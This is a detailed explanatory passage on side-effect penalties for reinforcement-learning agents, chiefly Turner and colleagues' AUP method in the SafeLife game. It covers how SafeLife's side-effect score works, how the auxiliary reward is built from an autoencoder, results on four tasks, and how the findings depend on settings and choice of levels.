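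Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They attributed AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and absolute penalty, and expected that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used both. In his 2022 thesis, Turner states more firmly that it would pass. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support much of this prediction. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability solved their versions of the crate, vase and conveyor belt problems. With an absolute penalty and the inaction baseline, it left the off-switch alone. They didn't test the stepwise baseline and absolute penalty together on the off-switch, so that part of the prediction remains an inference.

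In these small levels, the main advantage of random rewards is that they need less computation. A handful was enough, while relative reachability needs a separate target for every state. This difference matters much more in an environment with millions of states, provided that a few random rewards can still be used to detect the changes a designer would care about.

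## SafeLife: the game, its side-effect score and the making of one random reward

SafeLife is a game for testing whether an agent can do a task without disturbing things its reward ignores. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced it because researchers often tested safety methods in small, hand-made levels, where a method might succeed only because it fits those levels. A program generates SafeLife's levels, so there is no fixed set for a method to fit.

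### Conway's rules

The game extends Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid, or cell, is either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbors, counting diagonals, and the whole grid updates at once at each time step:

- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies.
- Every other cell stays as it is.

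Under these rules, a 2-by-2 block of living cells never changes, because each cell has three living neighbors. A row of three living cells alternates between horizontal and vertical. The two end cells die because they have only one living neighbor each, and the empty cells on either side of the middle cell come alive because they have three.

Some patterns are much more fragile than others. If a block loses one cell, the gap has three living neighbors and fills at the next step. If the row of three loses any cell, the other two die. If a cell is added next to the middle of the row, nine steps later there are four rows of three spread over a square seven cells wide.

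### The agent and the colors

The *SafeLife* documentation lists nine actions. The agent can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it in four directions, or do nothing, which is the no-op that AUP needs. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it, so they neither come alive nor die while it stands there. Without this rule, a lone cell would die before the agent could add a second.

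Because of freezing, the agent can do damage just by walking past. Suppose it steps up to the end of the row of three while the row points toward it, and then walks away. Freezing keeps the nearest cell alive when it should have died, so the row turns into the four-cell shape that grows into four rows. If the agent reaches the same square one step later, when the row lies crosswise, freezing stops a cell from coming alive, and the whole pattern dies. *Introducing SafeLife*, the launch post from Partnership on AI, the nonprofit where Wainwright and Eckersley developed the game, shows larger patterns that collapse or grow chaotically after the agent walks through them.

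Colors determine what the agent earns. The cells it creates are gray, and it gets three points for each new living cell on a blue goal square. It gets one point for each red cell that disappears and one for reaching the exit, which in some levels opens only after the agent has done part of the task. It loses the corresponding points if a goal pattern breaks or red cells return. It neither gains nor loses points when green or yellow cells appear or disappear. A new cell takes the color of most of the living cells that produced it, so a green pattern stays green as it spreads.

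Spawners randomly create living yellow cells next to themselves. They soon fill any gap the agent leaves in a yellow pattern, but nothing refills a green one. Levels can also contain walls, crates the agent can push, and trees, which are living cells that never die. The board wraps around at the edges.

An agent rewarded only for points has an incentive to destroy green cells. Partnership on AI describes one that learned to build 2-by-2 blocks on the blue squares and cleared nearby green patterns to make room. Another learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything, since most patterns in that task collapse when disturbed.

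### Billions of states

The gridworlds have dozens of states. Turner and colleagues give the number of states in a SafeLife level as millions in one version of their paper and billions in another. Even a low estimate could plausibly be in the billions. Wainwright and Eckersley's test levels have 26 by 26 squares, and just four living cells can be placed on a board that size in about 8.6 billion ways, although not all of them could arise in play.

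Damage can also take longer to appear than in the gridworlds, because a disturbed green pattern may keep changing long after the agent has left. Spawners, when present, make the next state partly random.

### The side-effect score

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with the green cells that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. It is a Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as an earth-mover distance, which is the lowest total cost of rearranging one pattern into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley set the cost of moving a cell from square x to square y at

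$$d(x,y) = \tanh\left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert_1}{5}\right)$$

where the distance between the squares is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Moving a cell one square costs about 0.2 and moving it five squares costs about 0.76. The cost approaches 1 for long distances, and 1 is also the cost of adding or removing a cell. A perfectly safe agent scores 0.

Destroying a 2-by-2 block adds 4 to the side-effect score because four cells are missing. This matches Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that disturbing a patch of green cells adds about 4. Turning one row of three cells into four rows of three adds more than 9, because there are nine extra cells and the original three have moved.

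A single snapshot would be misleading for patterns that keep changing. If the agent delays the row of three by one step, the row is horizontal when it would have been vertical, although nothing important has changed. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore run the board for another 1,000 steps after the episode, with and without the agent's interference, and compare how often each square holds a green cell, which gives the delayed row a score of 0.

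The side-effect score uses the inaction baseline from the gridworld comparison, applied once at the end. This gives the agent no incentive to undo its work, because the agent never receives the score. Wainwright and Eckersley insist on keeping the score out of training, and they would consider training with a penalty that singles out green cells to be cheating. The AUP penalty avoids this because it doesn't refer to color.

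The side-effect score covers only changes to green patterns. An agent can push crates around or disrupt yellow patterns and still score 0. Making a green pattern larger worsens the score, just as destroying its cells does.

### Why a random number for every state no longer works

In the gridworlds, each random reward gave every state its own random number. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the 2020 essay that first reported SafeLife results, Turner explains that this would take far too much experience in SafeLife, because any one of millions of states could be the best one for a given random reward.

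A neural network can handle a large number of states only by generalizing from the states it has seen to similar ones. It can't do this if each state's reward is an independent random number, because even two boards that differ by a single cell in a far corner have unrelated rewards. In a million steps, the agent can visit at most 0.1% of a billion states, and it would know nothing about the rewards of the rest.

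Even with perfect Q-values, destroying a pattern might barely change the auxiliary values, as in the enlarged crate example. An auxiliary reward for SafeLife has to give similar boards similar values, so that a network can learn it and so that losing access to a whole kind of board can lower the best reward available.

### Turning a screen into one number

The agent first takes 100,000 random actions, 12,500 in each of eight randomly generated levels, and saves what it sees. Each full frame is a color image of 350 by 350 pixels, or 367,500 numbers. Turner and colleagues shrink the frames by averaging neighboring pixels and keep only brightness. Green and gray cells therefore differ in the next stage's input only if one is brighter than the other.

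The saved frames are used to train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the frame from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. In the main SafeLife experiments, the list has only one number, so training pushes the encoder toward the single number most useful for reconstructing the frame.

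A variational autoencoder adds some uncertainty. For each frame x, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, q(z|x), and the decoder works from a value z drawn at random from that curve. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the decoder gives the original frame a high probability. The second penalizes bell curves that differ from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This penalty discourages the encoder from scattering frames over an unlimited range of values.

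"Continuous Bernoulli" refers to the formula for p(x|z), the probability the decoder gives to each pixel. Many variational autoencoders use the ordinary Bernoulli distribution, which describes something that is either 0 or 1, such as a coin toss. Pixels can take any brightness between 0 and 1. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, pointed out that the usual formula then leaves out a constant needed to make the probabilities add up to 1. They replaced it with

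$$p(x\,|\,m) = C(m)\,m^{x}(1-m)^{1-x}$$

where m is the decoder's output for the pixel and C(m) is the missing constant. C(m) is 2 when m is 0.5 and grows without limit as m approaches 0 or 1, so including it pushes the decoder toward sharper images. On handwritten digits, this gave visibly sharper samples than the usual formula. For AUP the choice is a technical detail, because the designers discard the decoder after training and keep only the encoder.

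The encoder's output is the auxiliary reward, so if the encoder turns the current screen into 0.3, the agent's auxiliary reward is 0.3. The auxiliary goal is therefore to reach screens with high outputs and stay there. Turner and colleagues left open why a network can learn a reward based on such a compressed description of the screen.

### What is random about this reward

The encoder reward is random in a different sense from the gridworld rewards. Its values depend on which levels the program generated, the random actions in the first 100,000 steps and the networks' random initial weights, instead of being drawn from a distribution. The direction of the goal is also arbitrary, because an encoder that output the negative of every number would allow equally good reconstructions and would give the agent the opposite auxiliary goal.

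The reward also contains a lot of information about the game, because the encoder is trained on actual frames. It responds to the visible differences between frames that help most with reconstruction, which probably include large changes in which cells are alive, so it may be more sensitive to broken patterns than an arbitrary function. But it is random with respect to the designer's preferences, since nothing in its training marks any change as bad, and Turner and colleagues did not choose it for its effect on green cells.

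The earlier version in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, from February 2020, had a more obviously random step. Its encoder compressed each screen into 16 numbers, z₁ to z₁₆, and Turner drew a random weight for each:

$$R_{1}(s) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{16} z_{16}$$

For encodings with more than one dimension, the later paper uses the same method, a weighted sum of the dimensions with each weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A one-dimensional encoding has only one value, so no sum is needed. The paper also tests a reward computed without the autoencoder, as a random weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen.

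Some reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Turner and colleagues' paper, wanted a better justification for this step. One asked why the reward should come from an autoencoder at all, and how more or less exploration would affect it. Exploration could matter because an agent acting at random rarely completes much of the task, so the encoder might give unreliable numbers for boards that only a skilled agent produces.

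### Learning what the agent could attain

The penalty requires Q-values for the encoder reward, so the agent spends the next million steps pursuing that reward and ignoring the SafeLife task. It trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that, after each batch of steps, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how far each update can move these probabilities, because one large change based on a few lucky steps could ruin a good policy.

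PPO normally trains a network to estimate the value of the current state. Turner and colleagues change this network to estimate a value for each action, which gives them the Q-values. They freeze it after a million steps, so the penalty function stays the same while the agent learns the task, unlike in the gridworlds.

The agent has no model of the game and doesn't use rollouts. It compares acting with doing nothing for one step, as model-free AUP did in the gridworlds. If an action starts a chain reaction, the penalty reflects the later damage only to the extent that the network has learned to predict it.

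The discount factor limits this further. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 because it suited the task reward. At higher values, an agent's expected gains tend to be cancelled out by the points it may later lose, which makes exploration difficult. At lower values, it puts too much weight on keeping its current points and gets stuck. Turner and colleagues kept 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. Damage that takes 100 steps to develop therefore has little effect on the penalty, even if the network predicts it perfectly.

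### Training on the task

A new PPO agent learns the SafeLife task with the AUP penalty over the remaining 3.9 million steps. It computes the penalty from the frozen network's Q-values for the encoder reward.

| Steps | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | Acts at random | Frames for training the encoder |
| Next 1 million | Pursues the encoder reward | Q-network for the penalty |
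| Last 3.9 million | Pursues the task reward minus the penalty | Final policy |

During the last stage, the penalty weight λ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. The appendix gives this final value, but one version of the main text gives 0.01. Suppose the encoder's outputs run from 0 to 1, and breaking a green pattern lowers the highest output the agent can reach from 1 to 0.9. If we ignore travel time, the auxiliary value falls from 33.3 to 30, a change of 3.3. The penalty is then 0.0033 at the start of the stage and 0.33 at the end, compared with the 3 points the agent earns for filling a blue square.

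Turner and colleagues start with a low λ because an agent that faces a large penalty before it has learned the task will do nothing. This reverses their gridworld advice to start with a high λ and lower it. With a rising λ, the agent first learns to earn points by any means and then has to learn to keep earning them with less disruption. The early disruption is harmless in a game, but a factory robot trained this way would break things. Nothing would restrain it during the first 1.1 million steps. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that such a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic settings.

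The example also depends on the range of the encoder's outputs, which training doesn't fix at 0 to 1. The SafeLife formula has no scale to correct for this, so doubling the outputs would double the penalty. Turner and colleagues note that, for this reason, auxiliary rewards aren't comparable across trials. The same λ could therefore make one agent more cautious than another.

Two of the four tasks had a different training schedule. One, with many green cells, got an extra million steps. For the other, which had spawners, the encoder and the Q-network trained on both an easier task and the full one. The agent then trained for 2 million steps on the easier task with the penalty in place, followed by 1.9 million on the full one.

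### What one auxiliary reward costs

The AUP and ordinary PPO agents normally get 5 million steps each in total. AUP uses 1.1 million of them, or 22%, before it begins the task, so it has less practice at earning points. On one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, an AUP trial took 8 hours and a PPO trial took 6. Part of the difference came from drawing and shrinking the game screens for the auxiliary reward. The rest of the training used the game's internal description of the board, which is quicker to process.

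Using more auxiliary rewards would quickly increase the number of training steps. Unlike the Q-learning in the gridworlds, PPO can't update every auxiliary estimate from the same step. It learns from actions chosen by the policy it is training, so each auxiliary reward needs its own million steps. Thirty rewards would take 30 million steps, six times the number allotted to the entire experiment. Turner and colleagues suggest that an algorithm able to learn from another policy's actions could train the auxiliary Q-values and the AUP policy at the same time.

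## SafeLife results in four tasks

In their main SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the AUP penalty on four tasks, using levels where the easiest way to earn points often destroys green patterns. In an "append" task the agent adds cells to blue squares, and in a "prune" task it removes red cells. "Still" means nothing on the board changes until the agent disturbs it, and "spawn" means the level contains spawners.

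- In append-still-easy, the agent fills blue squares on a still board with some green patterns.
- In prune-still-easy, it removes red cells from a still board.
- Append-still is like append-still-easy but has more green cells to avoid.
- In append-spawn, the agent fills blue squares while spawners keep producing yellow cells.

Removing cells is much easier than building with them. In Wainwright and Eckersley's tests on similar still levels, ordinary PPO agents completed 76% of the removal task in an average of 69 steps, compared with 48% of the building task in 499 steps. Even an agent that acts at random will eventually finish the removal task.

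### The agents and the runs

The PPO agent pursues only the task reward. The AUP agent uses the same algorithm but adds a penalty computed from the encoder reward. A third agent uses DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, without a penalty. The fourth agent, Naive, uses PPO and loses points when cells differ from their starting state. A fifth agent uses a random-projection reward instead of the encoder reward.

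The Naive penalty comes from Wainwright and Eckersley, who wanted a simple baseline for better methods. In their version, the agent loses a point when a cell changes from its starting state and regains the point if the cell changes back. Cells that contain the agent or its goals don't count. They tried larger and smaller penalties and found that one point per cell gave a good balance between finishing the task and avoiding damage.

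For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels, called curricula. They trained agents on several levels together because PPO seemed unable to learn them one at a time. They trained each kind of agent with five random seeds on three of the curricula and three seeds on the fourth, which makes 18 runs per agent for each task, except that they did not run DQN on the fourth curriculum. Their post announcing the paper gives three seeds for every curriculum, which would make 12 runs.

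### Fewer side effects in all four tasks

The AUP agent had a lower average side-effect score than the PPO agent in every task, but the size of the difference varied a lot. The results below are from the end of training, after 6 million steps in append-still and 5 million in the other tasks.

| Task | AUP side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP reward compared with PPO | Naive compared with AUP | DQN reward |
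|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, lower reward | Higher than AUP in the end |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, lower reward | Similar to AUP |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, lower reward | Higher than AUP |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all | Very low |

The append-spawn result best addresses the worry that a penalized agent does less damage only because it does less of everything. The AUP agent earned 11% more reward than the PPO agent, and its episodes were 67% as long. The shorter episodes may explain part of the reduction in side effects, but probably not all of it. The AUP agent caused 39% as much damage in 67% as many steps, which is roughly 42% less damage per step.

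The AUP agent did this with less practice on append-spawn levels, 1.9 million steps compared with the PPO agent's 3 million. In append-still-easy, the AUP agent also started on the task 1.1 million steps late, but it matched the PPO agent by step 2.5 million and overtook it by step 2.8 million. It caught up after 1.4 million steps of practice, while the PPO agent took 2 million to level off.

Partnership on AI had written that a safety penalty would necessarily reduce performance unless the task itself was well aligned with safety. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones. No policy can earn more task reward than the optimal one, but a PPO agent may be far from optimal after 5 million steps, so a penalty could increase the reward it earns. In append-still-easy, for example, the AUP agent overtook the PPO agent, and the DQN agent eventually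 earned more than the AUP agent. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might work as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides the agent toward good behavior sooner. The main evidence for this is the faster learning. Such an effect would be surprising, because designers normally need to know the task to write a useful shaping reward.

The worry about inactivity applies much more to append-still. The AUP agent had 63% of the PPO agent's side effects, but it earned less reward and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. An episode ends after about 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the exit, so many of the AUP agent's episodes probably ran out of time. If the episodes that did finish took 300 steps on average, about two-thirds of all episodes would have timed out. Some of the reduction in side effects may therefore have come from the agent's difficulty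 in getting anything done.

In prune-still-easy, the AUP agent earned about as much reward as the PPO agent but avoided only a quarter of the PPO agent's side effects. Turner and colleagues list this as an open question because AUP did much better in append-spawn, which seems far more difficult. This may be because disrupting everything, as one of Partnership on AI's agents learned to do, clears red and green cells together, and a small penalty for the green cells may not be enough to make the agent work more carefully. In the append tasks, however, destroying a green pattern earns nothing by itself and only makes room for building.

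### Why the Naive penalty works on still boards

On a still board, only the agent changes cells, so counting changed cells is nearly the same as measuring side effects. If the Naive agent destroys a green 2-by-2 block, it loses 4 points and its side-effect score rises by 4. Filling one blue square earns only 3 points, so destroying the block to make room for one new cell isn't worth it. The AUP penalty measures the same damage indirectly, through changes in the agent's ability to pursue the encoder reward. Turner and colleagues attribute Naive's low side-effect scores in the still tasks to the close correlation between its penalty and the side-effect score.

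Naive is therefore a strong baseline for AUP in these tasks. Its penalty is close to the right one, although it doesn't single out green cells, and it needs no encoder or auxiliary training. On side effects, AUP did about as well as Naive in append-still-easy and worse in the other two still tasks.

The penalty that made the Naive agent safer also lowered its reward in all three. The agent loses a point for any change outside its goals, whether or not the change matters or can be undone. For example, if it moves a crate to an empty square, it loses points until it moves the crate back, while AUP should penalize the move only slightly if the agent can easily reverse it. Partnership on AI describes a building agent with this penalty that wandered the board looking for another safe place to build and never found one. A removal agent did better. It removed most of the red cells without harming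 the green ones, but took much longer than an agent with no penalty.

Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects and task performance on 100 levels of each type. They reported side effects as a share of the largest possible score and task performance as a share of the points available.

| Task and penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Green side effects | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
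| append-still, none | 48% | 35% | 499 |
| append-still, 1 point | 42% | 21% | 773 |
| append-still, 2 points | 27% | 13% | 978 |
| append-spawn, none | 48% | 27% | 867 |
| append-spawn, 1 point | 29% | 23% | 996 |
| append-spawn, 1.5 points | 3% | 7% | 1,001 |

With a penalty of one point in append-still, the agents caused 60% as much damage as they did without it and completed 88% as much of the task. AUP's 63% in the same task is no better. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different levels and trained their agents differently, but it suggests that AUP had little advantage over simply counting changed cells when nothing else was moving.

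Spawners make the same penalty almost useless. If they add 20 yellow cells soon after an episode begins, the Naive agent loses 20 points without having done anything and would have to fill seven blue squares to make up the loss. The penalty also rises and falls at random as yellow cells appear and die, so the agent struggles to learn which of its actions earn points. In append-spawn, Wainwright and Eckersley's one-point penalty reduced task completion from 48% to 29% but green side effects only from 27% to 23%. Turner and colleagues' Naive agent usually earned nothing in this task and wandered erratically.

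The penalty can even cause damage. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents destroyed spawners to keep the board close to its starting state. In a removal task with spawners, a penalty of half a point per cell raised the side effects on yellow patterns from 9% to 91% of the maximum. Partnership on AI shows one such agent destroying the spawners, then damaging green patterns while it removes red cells, because it had learned in training to focus on yellow patterns.

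The same fault made the starting-state agents block the pallet in the gridworlds. AUP's stepwise baseline avoids it because yellow cells spread whether or not the agent acts, so their growth mostly cancels out of the penalty. Of the four tasks, only append-spawn tests this advantage, and it is also where AUP improved most clearly on both PPO and Naive.

### How much the results depend on the levels

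The 18 runs for each task share only four sets of levels, or curricula, and the choice of curriculum had a large effect. Turner and colleagues plotted the results for each curriculum separately and concluded that AUP's performance was sensitive to which levels the program generated. In their post, they ask how often AUP would do relatively worse because of the levels it was given. Four curricula per task are too few to estimate this with much precision, and adding more seeds on the same levels wouldn't help much.

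An earlier draft of the paper reported only three trials per task, each with a new set of eight levels.

| Task and measure | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy, AUP side effects as a share of PPO's | Less than 5% | 27.8% |
| append-still, average episode length | AUP about half of PPO's | AUP about 780 steps, PPO 472 |
| append-spawn, AUP side effects as a share of PPO's | 46% | 39% |
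| append-spawn, AUP reward as a share of PPO's | 131% | 111% |

The most striking change between versions is in append-still, where AUP went from finishing much faster than PPO to finishing much more slowly. The versions also report different final penalty weights, so the additional runs may not explain the whole difference. The reduction in append-spawn appears in both versions, which makes it more convincing than the reductions in the other tasks.

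The 27.8% figure for append-still-easy is also uncertain. When Turner and colleagues later varied AUP's settings on this task, they retrained agents with the default settings, using five seeds on each of three curricula. This time they averaged over the last 100 episodes. AUP's side effect score was 2.19, about 52% of PPO's 4.25 and nearly twice the share in the main comparison. AUP also earned 98% of PPO's reward, whereas in the main comparison it earned more than PPO. AUP clearly reduced side effects in both sets of results, but the exact size of the reduction is unreliable.

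Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the experiments only once. The many seeds show how much agents vary within that round of data collection, but repeating the whole comparison on new curricula would better test whether the averages replicate.

They also chose the settings using append-still-easy alone and kept them for the other three tasks. That makes the other tasks a fairer test, and AUP still had fewer side effects than PPO in each one. But the largest percentage reduction in the main comparison came from the task used for tuning, so it probably overstates how well AUP would do on a new task. A NeurIPS reviewer of Turner and colleagues' draft noted that a designer who needs AUP can't measure the true side effects, so it's unclear how they would choose between trained agents or decide when to stop training. The reviewer asked whether the penalty itself would be a good enough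 guide.

The experimenters scored the agents on the eight levels used for training. This gives AUP no unfair advantage over PPO, because both trained on those levels and neither received the side-effect score. But an agent that trains on eight levels for millions of steps could learn a safe route through each one without learning to be careful in general. Wainwright and Eckersley guarded against this by scoring their own agents on separate benchmark levels. The main AUP comparison therefore shows that the penalty can reduce damage on the training levels, but not how the same agents would behave on new ones.

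### What a lower score is worth

Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that several of the draft's learning curves overlapped heavily, so it was unclear how much AUP's better averages mattered in practice. The shaded band around each curve covers one standard deviation either side of the average. It shows how much individual runs differ, so two bands can overlap even when the averages clearly differ. If all 18 runs in the published comparison were independent, the uncertainty in their average (the standard error) would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the runs share four curricula, it could be closer to half a standard deviation.

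The overlap matters more to a designer who trains one agent and has to use it. Even if AUP agents do less damage on average, a particular AUP agent could easily do more than a particular PPO agent. The designer would have no side-effect score with which to check whether theirs was one of the more damaging ones.

The same reviewer asked what it meant for AUP to have 46% of PPO's side effects in append-spawn, and how this would translate to more realistic environments. As a rule of thumb, disturbing a green pattern in the game adds about 4 to the side effect score, which gives a partial answer. In the repeated runs on append-still-easy, PPO's score of 4.25 therefore corresponds to about one disturbed pattern per episode, and AUP's 2.19 to about one every two episodes.

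An average can hide differences that would matter a great deal outside the game. An agent that breaks one pattern in every second episode averages about the same as one that breaks ten patterns in every twentieth episode and none in the others. In a factory, the second agent might be much more dangerous if the owners could replace one broken machine but not ten. The score also weights every green cell equally, whereas a factory contains both paper cups and expensive machines. A 61% reduction in SafeLife's score therefore doesn't imply a 61% reduction in the cost of accidents elsewhere.

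One reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper called the draft "a very significant contribution", but considered it a proof of concept that AUP could scale to complicated environments with limited overhead, not a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, after discussion all the reviewers considered the experimental results significant and novel.

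That reviewer had asked for another learning algorithm and a comparison with reachability penalties. The published version added DQN, but only without a penalty, so the experiments don't show whether AUP works with any algorithm other than PPO. They also don't include relative reachability, the main competing method in the gridworlds. A different reviewer wanted a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping a specified cost below a limit. To use it here, the designer would have to specify the cost, and a cost based on green cells would give the agent information that AUP is supposed to work without.

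## Changing the number and kind of auxiliary rewards in SafeLife

The main SafeLife experiments used one auxiliary reward, an encoding of one number, eight levels and a final penalty weight of 0.1. To see how much these choices mattered, Turner and colleagues varied them on append-still-easy. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards and final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, changing one setting at a time from the defaults. They also tried every combination of 8, 16, 32 or unlimited levels (a new level every episode) with encodings of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers.

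### How far the scores vary by chance

With the default settings, side effects were 52% of PPO's in the sweep and 27.8% in the main comparison. This gap gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. It amounts to about one point on the sweep's scale, so a smaller difference between two settings could easily be noise. This standard is a little strict, because Turner and colleagues used the same levels for all settings with the same number of levels, which removes some of the variation. But they report only averages for the sweep, so there is no better standard.

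The first version of the sweep, in Turner and colleagues' draft, was much less reliable. In it, the default AUP agent earned 117% of PPO's reward with no side effects. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted the zero because the learning curve for the same settings appeared to be above zero. The sweep had counted only the last episode of each run, and there were three runs per setting, so the zero was based on three episodes.

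### Raising the penalty weight

The table shows the published results for different penalty weights and numbers of auxiliary rewards, all with eight levels. The last column divides side effects by reward, to separate agents that avoid side effects while earning reward from agents that do very little.

| Agent | Side-effect score | Reward | Side effects per 10 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
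| AUP, default settings | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.7 |
| Final weight 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Final weight 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Final weight 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | – |
| Two auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 | About 64 |

Adding the penalty at its default weight roughly halved the damage per point of reward and barely reduced the reward. Raising the weight further made the agent less active overall. At 0.5, it caused 45% as much damage as the default agent and earned 39% as much reward, so it did no less damage per point earned. At the highest weights, the agent stopped moving.

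The schedule may be partly responsible. The penalty weight rises over the same 3.9 million steps whatever its final value, so a higher final weight also means a faster rise. The weight reaches 0.1 after about 77,000 steps if its final value is 5, but takes all 3.9 million if its final value is 0.1. Since a large early penalty can push an agent into inaction, some of these agents might have done better with a slower rise.

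Unlike in the gridworlds, a designer can't work out the highest usable weight in advance. They would have to find it by trial and error, and might have to repeat this for each new encoder.

### Why more auxiliary rewards did worse

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, a second auxiliary reward made little difference, but with four, the agent lost more than two-thirds of its reward and caused 72% more damage than with one. The agent with eight had a low side-effect score only because it did almost nothing. These results surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain them.

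Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, since the agent trained on the task for 3.9 million steps regardless of the number of auxiliary rewards. Adding auxiliary rewards also doesn't simply make the penalty larger, because the formula averages over them. A larger penalty would have produced a different pattern. The agent with four auxiliary rewards earned somewhat less than the one with a final weight of 0.5, yet caused nearly four times as much damage.

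The extra rewards may not have added any new goals. Turner and colleagues describe a single encoder, and these agents used the default encoding of one number. Each auxiliary reward is then the encoder's output, or that output times a random number between 0 and 1. Such rescaling changes only the size of the Q-values. If the networks had learned the Q-values perfectly, eight auxiliary rewards would have given the same penalty as one, or a penalty about half as large. Neither penalty should freeze an agent that moves freely with one auxiliary reward.

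Errors in the learned Q-values are a more likely explanation. Suppose a harmless move doesn't change the true auxiliary value, but each network's estimate of the change has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one network, the estimated change is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value for about 8% of such moves, so the agent can find moves with almost no penalty. With eight networks whose errors are independent, the average absolute change is around 0.8, and almost every move gets a substantial penalty. Doing nothing still has a penalty of exactly 0. Averaging more networks doesn't cancel the errors, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging. This might explain why the agent froze, but nobody has tested it.

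A student project gives some weak evidence that more auxiliary rewards needn't hurt. Saxena and Crowley, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, trained agents to reach a goal in SafeLife without being told to spare the green cells. They took their auxiliary rewards from a neural network with fixed random weights, and one network learned the task and all the auxiliary Q-values together. The lowest side-effect scores they reached were:

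| Agent | Lowest side-effect score |
|---|---|
| DQN, no penalty | 5.165 |
| DQN with AUP, trained in stages | 3 |
| Combined network, 1 auxiliary reward | 2.861 |
| Combined network, 2 auxiliary rewards | 2.806 |
| Combined network, 4 auxiliary rewards | 2 |
| Combined network, 8 auxiliary rewards | 2 |

These are each agent's best scores, which can be much better than its usual performance. The project also used a different task and learning algorithm. Even so, the scores improved slightly as the number of auxiliary rewards rose. Saxena and Crowley also tried a network that predicted the whole penalty directly, but most of its episodes ran out of time before the agent reached the goal. The way the agent learns the penalty may therefore matter as much as the number of auxiliary rewards used to compute it.

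Relying on one auxiliary reward carries a different risk. The Q-network for that reward stays fixed while the agent learns the task, so with enough practice the agent might find damaging actions that go unpenalized. After a reviewer of their draft asked whether this would happen past 5 million training steps, Turner and colleagues ran three seeds to 15 million. Side effects fell by 24% in append-still-easy, 53% in append-still and 12% in prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% in append-spawn. These runs show no general sign of the problem, though three seeds are too few to tell whether the rise in append-spawn was noise.

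### Larger encodings and more levels

The next table gives the side-effect score followed by the reward for each combination of levels and encoding size.

| Levels | PPO | 1 number | 4 numbers | 16 numbers | 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.52 / 32.1 | 2.91 / 35.4 | 2.49 / 25.6 |
| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 3.41 / 30.7 | 4.25 / 28.1 | 3.95 / 27.9 |
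| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.39 / 27.7 | 3.93 / 29.3 | 4.05 / 26.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 4.22 / 30.7 | 3.95 / 32.0 | 4.16 / 29.5 |

AUP had a lower side-effect score than PPO in all 16 combinations. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 4.05 against 4.12 with 32 levels and 64 numbers, but AUP would be unlikely to score lower every time if the penalty had no effect, even allowing for all the agents in a row sharing one PPO result.

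Larger encodings mostly led to more side effects, and during training they slowed the agent's improvement at earning the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues found the increase in side effects puzzling, because a richer description of the screen might be expected to make the auxiliary reward easier to learn. They think the Q-values learned with larger encodings were probably poor, which would make the penalty an unreliable guide to damage.

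But agents with larger encodings also tended to earn more reward. Averaged over the four rows, increasing the encoding from one number to four raised the side-effect score from 3.0 to 3.4 and the reward from 27 to 30. Side effects per point of reward stayed about the same, so the smallest encoding seems to have made the agent less active as well as more careful. Encodings of 64 numbers were clearly worse than encodings of one, with a higher side-effect score and about the same reward.

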